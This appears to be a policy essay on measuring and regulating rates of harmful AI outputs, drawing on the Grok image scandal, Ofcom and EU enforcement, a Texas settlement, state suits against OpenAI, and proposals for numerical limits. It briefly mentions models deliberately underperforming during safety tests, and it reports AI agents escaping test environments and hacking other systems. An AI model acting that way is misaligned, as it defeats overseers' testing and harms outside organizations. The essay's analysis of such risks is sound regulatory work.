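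The research group AI Forensics analyzed a second sample of more than 20,000 Grok images, and Google's Gemini classified 2% of them as showing people aged 18 or younger, according to the group's *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The researchers checked that 2% by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, according to the group's *Flash Report*. That is about 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of CCDH's 0.5%, and the difference is too large to be chance. Both results can be right, because AI Forensics published before CCDH's 11 days were over and used a different definition. A regulator who quoted either figure without its definition could be off by a factor of three.

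The larger total is better supported. The New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 of Grok's images and checked a selection by hand, according to an article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). It cautiously estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days. CCDH also counted men and children and covered two more days, so the estimates are compatible.

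Neither estimate is a count of unlawful images. For adults, legality often depends on consent, which CCDH didn't assess (Particle.news, *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*). Children can't consent, but "sexualized" covers more than the legal definitions of child abuse material do. Staff at the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove such material, compare every image with the criminal threshold (Internet Watch Foundation, *Our Methodology and Data Standards*). In early January, the foundation reported finding "criminal imagery" of girls on a dark web forum where users said they had made it with Grok (Internet Watch Foundation, *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'*, 2026). If those users were telling the truth, Grok could produce illegal material, but the finding doesn't show how often it did.

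The 65% in CCDH's sample depends on what users asked for as well as on what Grok refused. A refusal produces no image, so the sample contains only requests that succeeded. The percentage therefore also doesn't measure how often Grok fulfilled sexual requests.

### What the authorities did about Grok

The images of children are illegal however rare they are, but the company's liability under British and EU law depends largely on its precautions. The rate at which the images appear is evidence of how good those precautions were.

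Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on January 12, 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the duties at issue, which include assessing the risk of illegal content, taking proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and removing it swiftly. CCDH's sample is useful evidence on the first two, because a platform that had tested the feature for even a day should have noticed a problem on this scale. On the duty to remove content, Engadget reports that 29% of the sampled images of children, or about 29 images, were still online on January 15.

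On October 14, Ofcom dropped, for now, the parts of the case about children's access to pornography so that it could concentrate on illegal content. It had made no finding against X by then. If the evidence supports a finding, Ofcom will first issue a provisional notice that X can answer, and it can eventually fine X £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when users said that the subjects hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

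Ofcom can ask a court to have a service blocked before an investigation ends, but only if the provider is probably breaking the law and the harm is too serious to wait. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, explains in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that this takes about as much evidence as a final order. He suggests that in urgent cases, grounds to suspect a breach should be enough. The worst of the Grok episode lasted about two weeks, so a regulator that waits for full proof will usually be too late. A lower threshold would let Ofcom act within days on a sample like CCDH's, but also on one in which most of the "children" were young-looking adults, so someone should at least have to look at the flagged images first.

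The EU already had a suitable law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under the DSA assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Because X left Grok out of its assessments, it can hardly argue that it had judged the chatbot's risk to be small, whatever the true rate of harmful outputs was. The Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026.

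Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that generate child abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the provisions. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The ban covers AI systems made to produce such images and other systems that lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" them and to correct misuse that people observe or report, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies automated decisions, had argued for limiting the ban this way to spare developers who take precautions. The ban doesn't require safeguards to stop every image, but it sets no numerical threshold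 for "reliably." If people make 100,000 forbidden requests a day, a filter that stops 99.9% of them still lets 100 images through. The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to its announcement *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

Outsiders will find it hard to measure whether a system complies. When the ban began, journalists at Indicator tested ten websites that offer to undress people in photographs. To avoid harming anyone, they uploaded a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). This strongly suggests that the sites would do the same with a real person, but it doesn't prove that they broke the ban, which protects only identifiable people. Indicator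 proposes legal protection for testers so that they can use donated photographs of real people. Nobody could donate photographs of children, so regulators will have to examine how a system works and what requests it has refused.

In the US, no federal regulator has powers like Ofcom's. California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI on January 14 and sent the company a letter two days later demanding that it stop.

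### When a company advertises a rate

A regulator can also act on a company's claims about how rare harmful outputs are, rather than on the harm itself. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, a hallucination being a confident statement that is false or misleading. Texas's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have violated the state's deceptive trade practices law. The company settled in September 2024, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

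The advertised rate of severe errors is hard to interpret without its denominator. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had announced its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 severe errors. But if the rate is per statement, and a summary contains 50 statements, it would allow about 2,700. To decide how carefully its doctors must check the summaries, a hospital needs to know which denominator is meant and what counts as "severe".

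The settlement deals with this fairly well by requiring Pieces to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The company paid no penalty, although the law allows up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims*, 2024). The settlement didn't establish Pieces' true hallucination rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told The HIPAA Journal that it had "accurately set forth its hallucination rate".

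Checking whether a company had a basis for its claimed rate of severe errors is much easier than measuring the rate. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. If a clinician needs five minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, that is 25,000 hours of work, or about 12 people working full time for a year. A company that hasn't done a comparable review, and has no less laborious method it can defend, shouldn't advertise the figure, even if it is correct.

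The states now suing OpenAI are challenging a vaguer claim. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. The complaints describe answers that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, or assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

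Few people take "safe" to mean that nothing can go wrong, so one harmful answer probably wouldn't make the word untrue. People call a medicine safe even if it seriously harms one patient in 100,000, but they expect the leaflet to mention that harm. The states' case will therefore be stronger if they can show that OpenAI knew of a particular danger and left it out when it described the product. If OpenAI's statements were about children, the relevant rate is the one among children, and a very low rate across all users would be a weak defense.

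A deception claim has an advantage over the private suits about suicide, because the states can argue that OpenAI misled the public without proving that ChatGPT caused any one death. But they have to prove what OpenAI told people, and a chatbot can be dangerous even if its maker said nothing false about it.

### Duties to test and report

Lawsuits over advertising can't restrain a company that makes no claims about its product. The EU's AI Act requires developers to look for dangers themselves. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a very rare failure can still be a serious risk if the harm is severe enough.

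The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a group that by default includes any model whose training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models (including by adversarial testing), reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes in detail how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.

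The Act's definition of systemic risk covers foreseeable misuse, since it includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health and safety. The code requires all signatories to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. An invented criminal record would probably not count as a systemic risk, however much it hurts the person concerned. Copied text comes under a separate copyright chapter, in which developers promise safeguards against infringing outputs.

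The code requires tests to include thorough elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. Signatories have to match the skill and resources of realistic attackers, for instance by improving the prompts, giving the model tools or training it further. They also have to guard against the model deliberately underperforming. So a developer can't rely on its own expert's failed attempt to elicit an output, as a party in a copyright case might, if a determined attacker would have tried harder.

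Like other adversarial prompting, elicitation shows what a model can do but not how often users receive harmful outputs. For weapons, evidence of the capability is usually enough to justify safeguards, because one successful attack could kill thousands of people. For bad medical advice, a regulator would also want to know how often patients get it.

**Serious incidents** include cases where a model has directly or indirectly led to a death, serious harm to health or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer must report even a single incident, no matter how many conversations caused no harm. Under the code, it must report a serious disruption of infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within 10, and other serious harm to health within 15.

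The reports will be a poor basis for calculating rates. Suppose one company reports 10 deaths and has a billion users, while another reports five and has 10 million. The smaller company's reported rate is 50 times as high, but perhaps it investigates every complaint, while the larger one hears only about deaths that reach the newspapers. A regulator that ranked companies by these reports would punish the one that looks harder. The reports are more useful for revealing a new kind of failure, which the regulator can then ask every developer to test for.

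Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It hadn't fined any developers by early December. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

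Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers these incidents, The Next Web reported in October in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. The argument has some force for a model that nobody outside the company can use. It is weak where the model affected real organizations, because they are harmed just as much when the company is only testing. If the exemption did apply, the code would have the odd result that the more aggressively a developer tested its model, the more harm it could cause without having to report it.

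### Counting users in distress

Some companies publish prevalence figures, which are estimates of how common something is across all their users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that in a given week, 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about

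$$800{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0015 = 1{,}200{,}000 \text{ people a week}$$

The same share of a billion weekly users would be 1.5 million. But the share may be different now, because the users and the detection method may both have changed.

The 0.15% measures what users wrote, not how ChatGPT answered, so it is not a failure rate. A regulator can use it to estimate how many people are exposed if the chatbot handles such conversations badly, but the number harmed also depends on how often it gives dangerous answers. If one in 1,000 of the 1.2 million people got a dangerous answer, that would be 1,200 people a week, compared with 12 if the rate were one in 100,000.

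OpenAI also published results from a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its automated graders found that an updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would not give the number of people who receive dangerous answers each week. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were hard, and an answer can fall short of its standards without being dangerous, for example by leaving out the number of a crisis line.

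A more useful figure would combine the two by measuring the share of users with signs of suicidal planning who receive an answer that a clinician considers dangerous. This would require human review of a random sample of those users' conversations. If reviewers read 3,000 and found no dangerous answer, the rate would be below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Up to 1,200 people a week could still receive a dangerous answer, so a company of this size would have to review many more conversations.

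OpenAI can already track its models' misbehavior in real use, as Williams and colleagues did to check their forecasts. However, reporters turned the 0.15% figure into headlines about a million suicidal users, while companies that published no such rates avoided this coverage. As long as publication is voluntary, companies have an incentive not to measure these rates. A regulator could remove that incentive by requiring every large developer to publish the same figures, calculated in the same way.

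### Should the law set a number?

If every developer had to publish comparable rates of harmful outputs, a legislature could set a limit, such as one dangerous medical answer per 100,000 medical conversations.

The main attraction is that people can check a number. Whether a company took "proportionate measures" can take Ofcom most of a year to decide. With a limit, a regulator could draw a random sample of a million medical conversations and fail any developer with more than ten dangerous answers. These are the chances that a developer would fail:

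| True rate | Expected dangerous answers in the sample | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Half the limit | 5 | 1.4% |
| Exactly the limit | 10 | 42% |
| Twice the limit | 20 | 99% |

The test separates good developers from bad ones quite well, and it gives developers that want to be sure of passing a reason to stay well below the limit. Developers would also know in advance what the law requires, which X and OpenAI cannot know from the phrase "reliably prevent".

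The test becomes impractical for the rarest failures. With a limit of one in 10 million, the regulator would need 100 million conversations for the same accuracy. Aviation regulators in the US and Europe do set limits of this kind, requiring that a failure that would probably destroy a large airliner have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers calculate that probability from the failure rates of separate parts and the backups for each one, rather than flying for billions of hours to measure it. A language model has no separate parts with known failure rates, so its developer can't do the same calculation.

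The denominator is a bigger problem, because a developer can change it to meet a limit without making patients safer. Suppose the limit is one in 100,000, and a developer finds one dangerous answer in 20,000 medical conversations, five times the limit. If an average conversation has ten answers, the developer can report a rate of one in 200,000 answers instead, which is half the limit. It could also lower the rate by counting questions about vitamins and gym routines as medical. A regulator can prevent this by defining the denominator and drawing the sample itself, but it would have to update the definition as people find new uses for chatbots.

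A single limit also ignores severity. A chatbot that recommends a useless herbal tea ten times would be treated the same as one that recommends a fatal dose ten times. Aviation regulators allow much higher rates for less serious failures, and an AI regulator could do the same. Even then, a developer's system could meet every limit on average while exceeding them for a small vulnerable group.

Another question is whether a developer that meets the limit can still be liable for harmful outputs. If meeting the limit protects it from all further claims, a company with a billion medical conversations a year could give 10,000 dangerous answers and owe nothing, even if it had ignored a complaint about one that it could have fixed in an afternoon.

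Numerical limits therefore seem most useful as a trigger. A developer that exceeds one would have to explain why and correct the problem by a fixed date, and the regulator would not first have to prove that the developer's precautions were inadequate. A developer that stays below the limit would still have to act on specific complaints and report serious incidents. For sexual images of children, a company should not be allowed to knowingly leave any in place, and the regulator can use the rate at which they are produced to judge whether the safeguards work.
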